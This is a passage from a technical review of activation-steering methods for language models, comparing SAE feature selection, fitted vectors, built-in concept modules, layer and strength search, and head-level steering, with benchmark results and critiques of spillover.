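Here r is the token's rank, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. The full definition subtracts the same quantity computed without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt. The score is about 0.8 if the best token has a probability of 0.8 and ranks near the top, and close to zero if steering leaves all 20 tokens improbable.

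One feature associated with the tokens "primary" and "Primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. With moderate steering, the model wrote a sentence about a teacher, and with strong steering it repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, the model described a girl with messy hair, and at a higher strength it repeated "hair".

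Among 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, high input scores were typical of the first half of the model, while high output scores were typical of the last third. Few features scored high on both, and those that did tended to produce words that often follow the expected one. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then tested the output score on AxBench, using Gemma-2-9B and AxBench's pairs of features and labels. They dropped features with output scores below a threshold and averaged the rest:

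| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

They report a nearly threefold improvement over AxBench's scores, but the filter accounts for only part of it. At layer 31, three quarters of the gain appeared before they removed any features. They suggest that different test instructions or an unstable judge may explain that early gain. Compared with their own rerun, the strictest filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

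The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose features failed the filter, while the averages for LoRA and prompting include every concept. The higher filtered average therefore doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward an excluded concept. The output score is still a useful check because it takes a single run of the model per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

A common alternative is to rank features by how strongly their activity correlates with the target behaviour and steer with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds this suboptimal across several methods and tasks. Features whose directions resemble that of a trained probe tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests adding related split features to the selection. For a narrow target, this could recover a missing part of the concept, but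 it could also bring in sibling concepts, so the added features would need checking.

### Fitting a vector to a feature

Chalnev and colleagues use the SAE to measure the effects of steering instead of supplying the vector. They steered Gemma-2-2B with 50,000 vectors and recorded how each changed the average activity of 16,384 SAE features in the generated text. For these runs they set each vector's strength so that it raised the model's prediction loss by the same amount. They then fitted a linear rule that predicts the effects y of any vector x:

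y = xM + b

M is a table with one column for each feature, and b contains the changes that the rule predicts before x contributes anything. To steer toward feature j, they use:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The column Mⱼ is the direction that most quickly increases the predicted effect on feature j. Subtracting the second term reduces the side effects that vectors tend to share. The researchers then rescale s to length one.

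They tested the method on nine topics by having the model continue the words "I think". A language model scored each text for the topic and for coherence, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. These are some of the best scores across steering strengths, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Topic | Difference-in-means | SAE decoder vector | Fitted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
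| Weddings | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Christianity | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The fitted vector performed best on seven topics, and difference-in-means did slightly better on the other two. Results on Gemma-2-9B were broadly similar, although difference-in-means sometimes did better. The decoder vector for London failed to make the model mention the city, even at high strengths.

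The subtraction addresses side effects that many vectors share, but it doesn't help distinguish the target from a similar concept. If the columns for the Golden Gate Bridge and the Bay Bridge are similar, the formula will raise both. At very high strengths, the fitted London vector produced only texts about fashion shows and art exhibitions in the city. The method also requires the SAE that measures the effects to have a feature for the target, and Chalnev and colleagues warn that only extremely large SAEs may have features for niche concepts.

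### The 2026 reply to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen attribute much of the poor result of SAEs on AxBench to the features and their labels. AxBench's labels came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of machine-written feature descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to the tags that people give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A post about Major League Baseball might be tagged "baseball" and "mlb". They used eleven forums, on subjects from cooking to law, and SAEs with about 131,000 features at layers 17 and 32 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

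For every post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they treated the feature as predicting the tag, and they kept the threshold that gave the best match. They measured the match with a version of F1 that makes tags of different frequency comparable:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + kFP + FN)

TP is the number of posts where both the feature and the tag indicate the topic, FP is the number where only the feature does, and FN is the number where only the tag does. The weight k depends on how common the tag is and on a setting the researchers chose by trial. For a tag on 1% of posts, k is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten missed posts. This favours features that are active mainly on tagged posts, even if they miss many of those posts.

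The researchers then kept only feature-tag pairs in which the tag appeared on at least 50 posts and the feature's output score was at least 0.001, and selected the 50 best of these. They clamped each feature at 20 strengths between 100 and 575 and chose the best strength for each pair by cross-validation.

On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, where it averaged about 0.6 on this model. Prompting still scored higher overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept score alone, so much of the remaining difference must come from relevance and fluency. For example, with the "China" feature, the model answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing, which scored zero for relevance. The "alcohol" feature worked better when a user asked how to say "good evening" in French, because the model answered correctly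 before advising the user to drink responsibly.

Jørgensen and Hansen reserved layer 17 and four forums for testing after they had tuned the procedure elsewhere. They also tested which parts of it mattered:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Select features without using the output score | Modest drop |
| Replace sparse SAEs with denser ones | Little difference |
| Give the selected features their old Neuronpedia labels | Still better than random features |
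| Use 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels | Close to AxBench's original result |

The comparison with old labels suggests that the procedure finds both better features for steering and better names for them. The modest role of the output score is surprising given Arad and colleagues' results. Perhaps matching features to human tags already removes most of the unsuitable ones. The procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with a different set of SAEs, so its success may depend on the model or on the SAE's training.

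The paper lists several answers where it says the judge missed the concept, but for narrow steering some of these verdicts seem correct. In one case, a model steered toward "cavalry" was asked to clarify the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" and began to talk about a horse. The judge gave it zero for the concept. A horse is only related to cavalry, so counting the answer as a success would hide the kind of spillover that makes a Golden Gate Bridge vector unreliable.

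### Whether the opposing results conflict

The three sets of scores come from the same benchmark and the same 9-billion-parameter model, but they answer different questions:

| Study | Features tested | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Features from a public catalogue | Automatic labels |
| Arad and colleagues | The same features, without those that have low output scores | The same labels, without those of the dropped features |
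| Jørgensen and Hansen | Features that best match human tags | Stack Exchange tags |

AxBench's result is for a typical labelled feature, and Jørgensen and Hansen got nearly the same result when they tested random ones. Their higher scores came from the 50 features that best matched each set of posts. Both findings can be correct, because a large SAE may contain many features that steer poorly and still have a good one for baseball.

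The claim that SAEs perform on par with LoRA is less well supported. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of training it on the new tags. Prompting did better with the tags than with Neuronpedia labels, possibly because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. They also used different layers and more test instructions than AxBench. A fair test would train LoRA and compute difference-in-means for the same tags, then steer at the same layers.

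These studies all start with features and look for labels, or keep only the tags that some feature matches well, so they don't measure how often an SAE has a good feature for an arbitrary concept. Someone who wants to steer toward the Golden Gate Bridge needs to know whether a suitable feature exists and how much it affects what the model says about other bridges, more than the average result over baseball, dinosaurs and alcohol. An SAE is a good source of candidate features when one is already available for the model, but training a new one for a single concept would be hard to justify when 72 labelled answers can produce a RePS vector.

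### Concept vectors built in during training

Researchers can avoid searching for features by giving a model labelled concept vectors from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* with Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. This kind of model learns to fill in hidden tokens and can generate several at once.

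The researchers first labelled over a trillion tokens of training text from web pages, code, mathematics and academic writing. To do this, they extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to mark which concepts appear in each chunk of text.

Steerling-8B has a concept module between its last transformer layer and the step that scores possible tokens. The module adds up contributions from the concepts, and a remainder carries information that the concepts miss. In simplified form:

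h = Σ cₖvₖ + r

Each concept k has a vector vₖ and an amount cₖ, and r is the remainder. The model scores a token y by taking the product of h with that token's own vector, W_y. If someone raises the amount of concept k by δ and leaves the rest alone, the score of every token changes by exactly:

change in score = δ (vₖ · W_y)

Suppose vₖ represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and its product with the token "bridge" is 0.5 and with "ferry" is 0.1. Raising the concept by 4 adds 2 to the score of "bridge" and 0.4 to that of "ferry". The difference of 1.6 multiplies the probability of "bridge" relative to "ferry" by about five. The immediate effect on token scores can be calculated directly here, whereas in an ordinary model steered at a middle layer, the later layers can change the effect in ways that are hard to calculate. The tokens the model writes still influence the rest of its answer.

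To test whether this design weakens models, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without concept modules across a thousandfold range of compute. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. It accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and they estimate that it would account for less than 1% in the largest models. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, relied more on them and less on the remainder, and had concept vectors that matched their labels more closely.

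These results support the idea that labelling concepts is practical, but accurate labels and exact arithmetic don't guarantee selective steering. The labels apply to chunks of text, and chunks about the Golden Gate Bridge often mention San Francisco. The bridge's vector may therefore partly represent the city, as a vector computed from an average difference would. Merging tags could also combine two concepts that a user wants to keep apart. The method works only for models trained this way, so users can't steer an existing Gemma or Llama model with it.

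## Choosing where and how strongly to intervene

Using a steering vector requires choosing a layer and a strength, and a poor choice of either can make a good vector look useless.

### Why one default layer can mislead

The best layer for steering varies between concepts. In an early layer, the model may not yet represent the concept in the form the vector captures. Near the end of the model, few layers remain to turn the added vector into a coherent answer. Many comparisons still use the same layer or layers for every concept. Bas and Novak used layer 15 for all 50 behaviours, and AxBench used two layers per model.

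Robertson and colleagues found that the performance of their Golden Gate Bridge vector in Gemma-2-2B depended on the layer. A language model gave each setting a concept score and a coherence score from 0 to 100, and the average of the two was the setting's utility. The bridge vector scored 46 to 48 at layers 13 and 20, but 53 to 59 at layers 24 and 25. A perfectly coherent answer that never mentions the bridge scores about 50, so someone who tried only layers 13 and 20 would probably have given up on the vector. AxBench steered the same model at layers 10 and 20.

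Fan and colleagues found that the range of effective strengths also differs in position and width between concepts, and depends on the prompt, the method and the model. A low score at a default setting is therefore weak evidence that a concept has no usable direction. For SteerEval, Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths but don't claim to have found the best settings for every concept, especially at the two narrower levels.

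### Searching layers and strengths together

Testing every combination of layer and strength takes a long time. Robertson and colleagues considered nine strengths, from 0.5 to 4.5, and 63 layers in Gemma 3 27B, or 567 combinations. Each took about four and a half minutes to test, because the model had to answer 100 questions and a second model had to judge the answers. Testing them all would take more than 42 hours for a single concept.

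The search used Tree-structured Parzen Estimation (TPE), which compares the settings that have scored well so far with the rest, then tries one that resembles the good ones. Each run was limited to 50 trials. On average, TPE beat a regular grid covering every fifth layer at three strengths after about 15 trials.

The range of strengths matters too. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* generally used strengths ranging from one that visibly changed the answer to one that made it incoherent.

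The outcome also depends on the score that the search maximises. Because utility is an ordinary average, a fluent answer without the concept gets half the maximum score, whereas AxBench's harmonic mean would give it zero. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes another rule that picks the layer and strength with the highest concept score among those that keep at least 80% of the unsteered model's general score. Neither rule accounts for related concepts. For the Golden Gate Bridge, a researcher could also exclude settings that produce more mentions of the Bay Bridge than a prompt does.

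### Using alignment to choose layers

Robertson and colleagues looked for a way to identify promising layers before running any trials. They used the activations at the last token of the prompt, where each concept's five pairs of instructions and 100 questions give 500 difference vectors per layer. They rescaled each difference vector to length one and averaged the cosine over all pairs:

A = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i < j

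A layer's alignment, A, is the average cosine between pairs of its difference vectors. Three vectors with pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 have an alignment of 0.7. With hundreds of vectors, A is almost the same as the squared length of their average after each is rescaled to length 1, so it is close to zero when the vectors point in many directions and mostly cancel out.

Layers with higher alignment tended to steer better, though the correlation between alignment and concept score was a modest 0.33 across the 20 concepts in Gemma 3 27B, according to Robertson and colleagues' project page. Alignment can still save time, because it only has to rule out bad layers. Robertson and colleagues restricted TPE to the 15 layers with the highest alignment and repeated the searches on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best utility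 found in a search fell from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best utility changed by only 0.16 points on average.

The search saves five or six trials, or roughly 25 minutes of computing per concept, which is useful but small in absolute terms. A developer also can't tell at the eighth trial whether the search has reached 95% of the best result, because the best result is known only when the search ends. The 95% threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds, since a coherent answer without the concept already scores about 50. If the best setting scores 80, a setting that scores 76 meets the threshold with only 26 of the 30 points that steering added.

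On some models, searching a fixed block of middle layers might have saved as much time. In Gemma 3 27B, the best layer for 16 of the 20 concepts lay between 28 and 34, so such a search would usually have found it. Robertson and colleagues compared their method with a search of all the layers, not with a fixed block. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layers were more spread out, from 24 to 45 for all but one concept, so alignment can help more there. The reduction in trials was also largest on that model, at 42.7%.

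### Directional granularity

Two concepts can have similar alignment and still differ in how hard they are to steer. Robertson and colleagues explain part of the difference by splitting alignment into two averages. The first, γ, covers pairs of difference vectors from the same question but different instructions, and the second, λ, covers pairs from different questions. A low γ means that different instructions give different directions for the concept even on a single question. If γ is high and λ is low, the instructions give similar directions for each question, but the direction changes from one question to the next.

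Each question has five difference vectors, which form ten pairs, so 100 questions give 1,000 pairs within questions. The 500 vectors form 124,750 pairs in total. The weights are therefore about 0.008 and 0.992:

A = 0.008γ + 0.992λ

Directional granularity is the ratio of agreement within questions to agreement overall:

G = γ / A

For example, suppose γ is 0.6 and λ is 0.3. Then A is 0.0048 + 0.2976, or about 0.302, and G is about 1.98. The instructions agree about twice as well within a question as across the whole set, so one average vector is a poor compromise. If γ stays at 0.6 but λ is 0.55, A is about 0.550 and G is about 1.09. One vector then represents the different questions almost as well as it represents a single question.

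G varied much less across real concepts than between these two examples. Averaged over layers, it ranged from 0.73 to 1.30 across the 20 concepts and three models, so 1.98 is far above this range. G can fall below 1 because pairs within a question always compare different instructions, while a fifth of the pairs across questions share the same instructions. When the wording of the instructions affects the direction more than the question does, that fifth can raise λ above γ.

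Concepts with higher granularity (G) were harder to steer. G had a correlation of about −0.46 with the best utility, and of 0.37 by rank (Spearman) and 0.44 by value (Pearson) with the number of trials needed to reach 95% of that utility. The main text presents each result as coming from a single model, but the appendices describe correlations over 60 pairs, with 20 concepts in each of three models. The reported significance levels also fit 60 pairs, not 20. Pooling models can create a correlation if one model has both lower granularity and better steering, as Gemma 3 27B does here. Pooling alone doesn't account for this correlation, however, because the published tables give rank correlations between G and utility of about −0.38, −0.45 and −0.51 within the individual models.

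These correlations are moderate. Even at −0.46, granularity accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in utility, too little to predict the result for a single concept. In Gemma 3 27B, "graphical", a habit of mentioning charts, had a granularity of 1.11 and a utility of 90.7, while "apathetic" had a lower granularity, 0.82, but a utility of only 74.2. The scoring may partly explain the low utility for "apathetic", because apathetic answers tend to get poor coherence scores. Prompts for apathy also scored low, with an average utility of 63.7.

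Robertson and colleagues write that granularity roughly follows how specific a concept is, but their table contains clear exceptions. "Cryptographic", a habit of mentioning encryption and blockchain, is a narrow topic, yet its granularity in Gemma 3 27B is only 0.74, which means its direction is stable. "Humorous" and "evil" are broad traits, but their values are 1.01 and 1.02, so their directions depend on the question. The bridge concept has a value of 1.06 in the same model and about 1.20 in the other two.

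Robertson and colleagues changed how they averaged the vectors, but this did little to solve the problem. Giving less weight to instructions whose effect varied between questions changed steering scores by 0.1 points on average across eight concepts, and dropping the least consistent instructions lowered the scores by 0.7 points. Steering along the main direction in which the questions differed from one another lowered the scores by 18.8 points, because that direction contained almost none of the concept.

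### Faults that can be fixed

Some steering vectors work badly for reasons unrelated to the concept. Robertson and colleagues combine checks for three such faults in a procedure they call GRACE (Granularity- and Representation-Aware Concept Engineering). The checks start from activations recorded when making the vector, so they need no steering trials, although the remedy for one fault needs a small pilot.

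When difference vectors are averaged, a few very long ones can dominate the result. Nine vectors of (1, 0) and one of (0, 10) average to (0.9, 1), which points slightly more toward the outlier than toward the other nine. Rescaling every vector to length one before averaging gives (0.9, 0.1) instead. The bridge concept benefited most from rescaling. In Gemma 3 27B, a few of its difference vectors were about ten times as long as the rest, and rescaling raised its utility by 6.5 points. Rescaling improved 12 of the 20 concepts in that model but had no general benefit in the other two models, where lengths varied less.

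Another problem arises when the directions from the five pairs of instructions form separate clusters. GRACE then keeps only the largest group of pairs whose directions all have cosines above 0.7 with one another. For "hallucinating" in Gemma-2-2B, the directions from two pairs differed from the rest at almost every layer where this rule removed any pairs, and excluding those two raised the score by 3.2 points. In Gemma 3 27B, the rule lowered the score for the same concept by 1.3 points at matched settings, so the researchers recommend running a ten-trial pilot before adopting it.

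The remaining fault is in the choice of layers. Robertson and colleagues measure alignment at the end of the prompt but steer with activations averaged over the response, and the best layers can differ between the two. Restricting the search to 15 layers noticeably harmed 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. One was the bridge in Gemma-2-2B, where the restriction excluded layers 24 and 25. GRACE computes the correlation between the two alignment profiles across layers. If it is below 0.2, GRACE searches the best 15 layers from each profile, usually 20 to 25 in all. This reduced the harmed combinations from eight to four.

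With all these remedies combined, GRACE found a better setting than an ordinary search for 50 of the 60 combinations and never a worse one, according to the project page. Part of this advantage may be luck, because the researchers used the same 100 questions to choose the best settings and to report the scores. Even after the search, the bridge vector reached a utility of 81.9 in Gemma 3 27B, below the 86.1 for an average prompt and the 90.2 for the best of five prompts.

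### Letting the vector depend on the input

When a concept's direction changes from one question to another, a natural remedy is to give each question its own vector. *FineSteer* (2026) writes the general form as:

v = f(h_q)

Here h_q is an activation that the model computes from the user's question. If f ignores h_q, every question gets the same vector.

Some methods adapt only the strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps a fixed direction d at each layer and learns a second vector c, which computes the strength from the current activation:

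h′ = h + (c · [h, 1]) d

Here [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 appended, so c needs one extra entry. If c is (0.5, 0, 1), an activation of (2, 3) gets a strength of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, while (−2, 3) gets a strength of 0. Varying the strength this way can prevent over-steering where the model already expresses the concept. But the direction d stays the same, so a positive strength still increases any other concept mixed into d along with the target. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) also adjusts the strength. Its system detects the target concept in the prompt, retrieves a vector for it, and then samples and calibrates the strength.

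Other methods change the direction as well. *Learning to Steer* (2025), which concerns models that accept images as well as text, makes a vector for each training input from a pair of contrasting prompts. It then trains a small network to predict that vector from the activation at the last token of the user's query, so new inputs don't need contrasting prompts. Robertson and colleagues also cite work by Jiaqian Li and colleagues on steering vector fields. In mathematics, a vector field assigns a direction to every point in a space, so a steering vector field would give different activations different directions. FLAS similarly computes a new direction for each step.

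Conceptors replace the single direction with a matrix. Herbert Jaeger developed them for another kind of neural network, and *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024) applied them to steering. A conceptor comes from the correlations R among the activations for a concept:

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

The constant a sets how selective the matrix is, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying an activation by C mostly preserves its components along directions in which the concept's activations are large and shrinks the others. With a equal to 1, the component along a direction in which the concept's activations have a mean square of 9 keeps 90% of its size, while one with a mean square of 0.25 keeps 20%. The matrix is the same for every input, but the change it makes depends on the activation. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) argues that this dampens noisy dimensions without distorting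 the model's other activations, and that conceptors can be combined with logical operations such as AND and NOT. A "Golden Gate Bridge AND NOT Bay Bridge" conceptor could be useful for narrow steering, but it would need a spillover test because the two bridges may share most of their directions.

Adapting the vector to the input doesn't guarantee fewer side effects. In Yang and colleagues' tests, HyperSteer, PSR and FLAS were among the methods that did more damage than prompting whenever they expressed the concept more strongly. The tests did not measure spillover to sibling concepts.

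### Steering fewer components

The residual stream combines the outputs of every earlier part of the model, so another approach is to change only the parts that matter for the concept. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head collects different information from earlier tokens, and the layer adds their outputs to the residual stream.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, go further and change individual numbers within an activation. Their argument starts from the way a layer multiplies an activation x by a matrix of weights W:

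Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + ...

Each number xᵢ controls how much of one column wᵢ enters the result, and different columns make different output tokens more likely. Adding a full steering vector changes thousands of these numbers at once, and some of the changes may be harmful. On yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B answered 70.5% correctly without steering and 73.7% when the best earlier method steered one attention head. Changing a single number in that head gave 74.5%. The researchers tested 32 of the head's 128 numbers, so the best one may have scored well partly by chance.

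Their method, AUSteer, looks at pairs of good and bad answers and counts how often each number is higher for the good answer. It selects at most 100 of the most consistent numbers in the whole model and rescales them:

x′ = x + γx

Here γ is the chosen strength multiplied by that consistency, and is unrelated to the γ in directional granularity. If a number is higher for the good answer in 80% of pairs and the strength is 0.5, γ is 0.4 and a value of 3 becomes 4.2. The rescaling keeps the sign, so it can move negative values in the wrong direction. If good answers typically have −2 and bad answers −3, it turns −2 into −2.8, closer to the bad answers.

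AUSteer nevertheless had the highest average accuracy across five reasoning and mathematics tasks in all three main models. In Gemma-2-9B, it averaged 84.0%, compared with 82.1% for the best earlier method and 78.2% without steering. Changing randomly selected numbers instead gave 79.1%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right ones. People rated its open-ended answers about as good as those of earlier methods, or slightly better. These results cover accuracy, toxicity and text quality, but provide no evidence that AUSteer reduces spillover to related concepts, and none of the tasks required steering toward a narrow topic.

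In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues aimed to keep steered text coherent. They made vectors for six personas, including evil, humorous and sycophantic, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The direction of a persona vector in the residual stream changed sharply at one attention layer and then stayed stable. Within that layer, they measured each head's contribution by the dot product of its part of the persona vector with the whole layer's vector. In each model, three heads contributed strongly to all six personas, and the researchers named them Style Modulation Heads.

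They then compared steering those heads with steering the residual stream or the whole attention layer. For each location, they calculated the average trait score that steering could achieve while coherence stayed at 80 or more out of 100. The three heads did best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For humour in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for the most common location, the residual stream at the end of a layer. Standard benchmarks would not have shown much of this difference, since accuracy on MMLU hardly changed for most personas, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent.

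This is good evidence that steering a few heads preserves coherence. Izawa and colleagues did not test whether a vector for one persona changed the others, so we don't know whether steering a few heads also reduces spillover. Spillover may still occur because all six personas use the same three heads, so choosing those heads does not separate humour from sycophancy. The heads may also be a poor place to steer toward the Golden Gate Bridge, because they mainly control style and, according to the researchers, have little effect on factual content. In two larger models, heads of this kind appeared in several layers.

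A head can contribute to a vector without affecting the answer much. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, therefore chose heads by testing their effects. They asked a model "What is time?" and told it to respond in prose or in verse. They then ran the prose prompt again but replaced one head's output with its output from the verse prompt. The effect of that head was:

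effect = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

Both probabilities come from the run with the replaced head. A head scores high if it makes the verse answer relatively more likely, and the researchers steered the highest-scoring heads. They also tested a faster approximation that estimates every head's effect at once.

The experiments covered three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks: writing verse, refusing requests and giving more critical feedback to a user who likes their own work. An answer counted as a success only if it got full marks for the concept, relevance and fluency. Averaged over all the steering strengths and numbers of attention heads tested, including many poor settings, the success rate was 40% for heads chosen by their effects, 34% for heads chosen with linear probes and 27% for random heads.

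For refusal in Qwen 14B, steering fewer heads made a good strength much easier to find. Steering every head succeeded 94% of the time at strength 1, but only 6% at strength 2 and never at strength 3. Steering only the 5% of heads with the largest effects succeeded between 80% and 90% of the time at every strength from 5 to 9, though it did not raise the best result.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also found that carefully selecting heads was sometimes unnecessary. In the same model, steering a random 3% of heads toward critical feedback at the highest strength succeeded every time on the original prompts. On a different test of sycophancy, the best method succeeded only 10% to 30% of the time. The scores show that steering can keep answers relevant and fluent, but the researchers did not measure spillover to other concepts. Their feedback test counts any increase in criticism as a success,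 so a vector that made the model criticise good and bad work alike would pass.

### Asking for a set amount

A user may want an email to be only slightly funny. Developers can adjust the steering strength, α, to control this, but equal steps in α don't produce equal changes in the text. For Feng, Zhao and colleagues' nervousness vector, the first unit of strength added 33 points to the score and the second added 51. To get a score of 70 from that vector, a developer could measure the scores at strengths 1 and 2 and interpolate, which gives a strength of about 1.5. This result would hold only for that vector, layer and model, and scores would still vary between prompts.

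An average score can also hide variation between answers. An average of 50 for the Golden Gate Bridge could mean that every answer mentions it moderately, or that half the answers focus almost entirely on it and the rest never mention it. Someone who wants a passing reference in each answer needs the spread of scores as well as the mean.

Researchers have studied control of degree more directly with prompts. *Beyond Steering* (2025) reports that prompting is promising when a user sets the level of one concept but gets substantially worse with two. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), Labroo, Sheth and colleagues used a similar framework. They asked three models with 11 to 14 billion parameters to write texts at five levels of a concept, from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers used rank correlation to measure how well the resulting order matched the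 requested one. A perfect match scores 1, and swapping two neighbouring levels in a set of five texts lowers the score to 0.9.

The table gives average correlations for short stories. In the columns with a second concept, the prompt also specified a randomly chosen level of that concept.

| Model | Humour alone | Humour with persuasiveness | Clarity alone | Clarity with politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
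| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Gemma could order stories by clarity almost perfectly, but it did worse when the prompt also specified politeness. How much control a model loses depends heavily on the model and the pair of concepts. Qwen lost little control of humour, and Gemma's correlation for formality fell only from 1.00 to 0.96 when the prompt also set assertiveness. Some interference may come from the concepts themselves, since a rude sentence can be clearer than a very polite one.

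These correlations measure whether the levels are in the right order, but not how strong each level is. A model could get a perfect score even if its level 4 story were only slightly funnier than its level 0 story, or if levels 1 to 4 were all extremely funny. Testing whether level 2 is moderate would require human ratings or reference texts for each level.

Labroo and colleagues tested prompts, not steering vectors, so their results don't show which method controls two concepts better. The effects of two vectors can add neatly at low strength but interfere at high strength, as they did for most of the trait pairs that Zeng and colleagues tested. A second vector also enlarges the search. With 15 layers and nine strengths, one vector has 135 possible settings and two have 18,225 combinations. To apply Labroo and colleagues' test to steering, a researcher could hold the politeness vector at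 one strength, vary the clarity vector, and check whether clarity rises in the intended order while politeness stays the same.
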